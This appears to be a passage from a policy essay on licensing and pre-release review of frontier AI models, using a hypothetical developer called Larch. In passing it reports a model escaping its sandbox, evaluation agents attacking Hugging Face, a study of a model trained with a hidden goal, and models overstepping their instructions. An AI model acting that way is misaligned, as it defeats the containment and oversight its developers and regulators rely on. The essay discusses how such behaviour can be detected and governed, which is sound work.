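Review at release would come too late for some models and would never reach others. Heath reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. Axios reported that November (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, a rule on release would miss the most capable models, whether it required approval or, like McKernon and colleagues' register, only a filing.

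OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment testing and close monitoring at the internal stage. A law could follow the same order. Before Larch let employees use Larch 3 as an agent on its own systems, a reviewer would check whether the model stayed within its instructions and whether the sandbox could contain it. The reviewer could leave tests for misuse by outsiders until Larch wanted to sell the model.

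A model can become dangerous before its training is finished. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Larch could predict the model's score at each checkpoint. If its predictions kept proving accurate, officials would have some reason to trust its forecast for the finished model. If a score jumped unexpectedly, they could ask Larch to pause training and test further.

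The tests also need supervision, because a small agency with poor security could cause the kind of accident it was set up to prevent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a government office that ran similar tests would need containment at least as good as a developer's.

Approval would also have to cover later updates. A regulator could handle these by agreeing on a plan in advance, as the FDA does for medical software. Nobody can recall open weights, so open-weight models need their full review before release. For other models, a regulator could approve a limited release first and widen it as evidence from real use came in. The US government tried something like this in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*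 (Stan, 2026).

### Who could do the judging

Guha and colleagues assessed whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible. They doubted that officials could tell a good filing from an empty one without a detailed audit. That problem matters even more for licences. An auditor needs a standard to apply and access to the company.

Anthropic recently gave METR unusually good access so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how far they depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

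Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, but Anthropic's reason for them deserves some weight, because publishing research methods could speed up the progress that worries people. The best compromise is probably to let a public regulator read everything and publish the reasons for its decisions, and to let a judge see the secret evidence if a developer appeals.

Access wouldn't settle every question. Much of the evidence that METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. A regulator in that position might have to say that it doesn't know, and whichever side had the burden of proof would then lose. Legislators should plan for this to happen often.

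The reviewers would also need varied skills. To judge Larch's safety case, an office would want a chemist who knows which steps in a synthesis are difficult, a specialist in breaking safeguards, and an engineer who can read the model's logs. People with these skills can earn far more at the labs. If the office borrowed them from the labs instead of hiring them, some would be judging former colleagues or future employers.

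### When would review be reliable enough to bind?

A regulator can measure its own reliability before it gets the power to reject models. It can do this most directly by asking developers to prepare models with known flaws, mixing them with ordinary ones, and seeing which ones its reviewers catch. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the three that succeeded also had its weights and training data.

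That is encouraging, but one model isn't enough to justify a licensing system. If reviewers caught 20 flawed models out of 20, their true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need to catch about 60 in a row to show that the rate was at least 95%. The exercise should include a similar number of sound models, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every flawed model.

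The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers might become very good at finding problems that researchers plant and still miss those that arise by accident in training. Reviewers therefore need a second kind of evidence, from models already in use. If a test found that Larch 3 overstepped its instructions in 4% of tasks, Larch's logs from ordinary customers should show a rate close to 4%. If the logs showed 15%, the test would need changing before anyone used it to block a model.

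Two teams that test the same model separately should also reach the same decision nearly every time. When they disagree, the regulator should find out whether they measured different things or used different thresholds. More testing can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires the legislature to set a clearer standard.

Different tests will meet these conditions at different times. Tests of whether a model stays within its instructions and reports its actions honestly look closest, because logs record what the model did and reviewers can repeat the tests thousands of times. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are further off, since they may need long trials with human volunteers, and nobody can check the results against real attacks. A law could make each test binding once it reaches a published level of reliability. For biological weapons, where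 waiting for better evidence could lead to many deaths, legislators might reasonably accept a less reliable test, even though it would wrongly delay more models.
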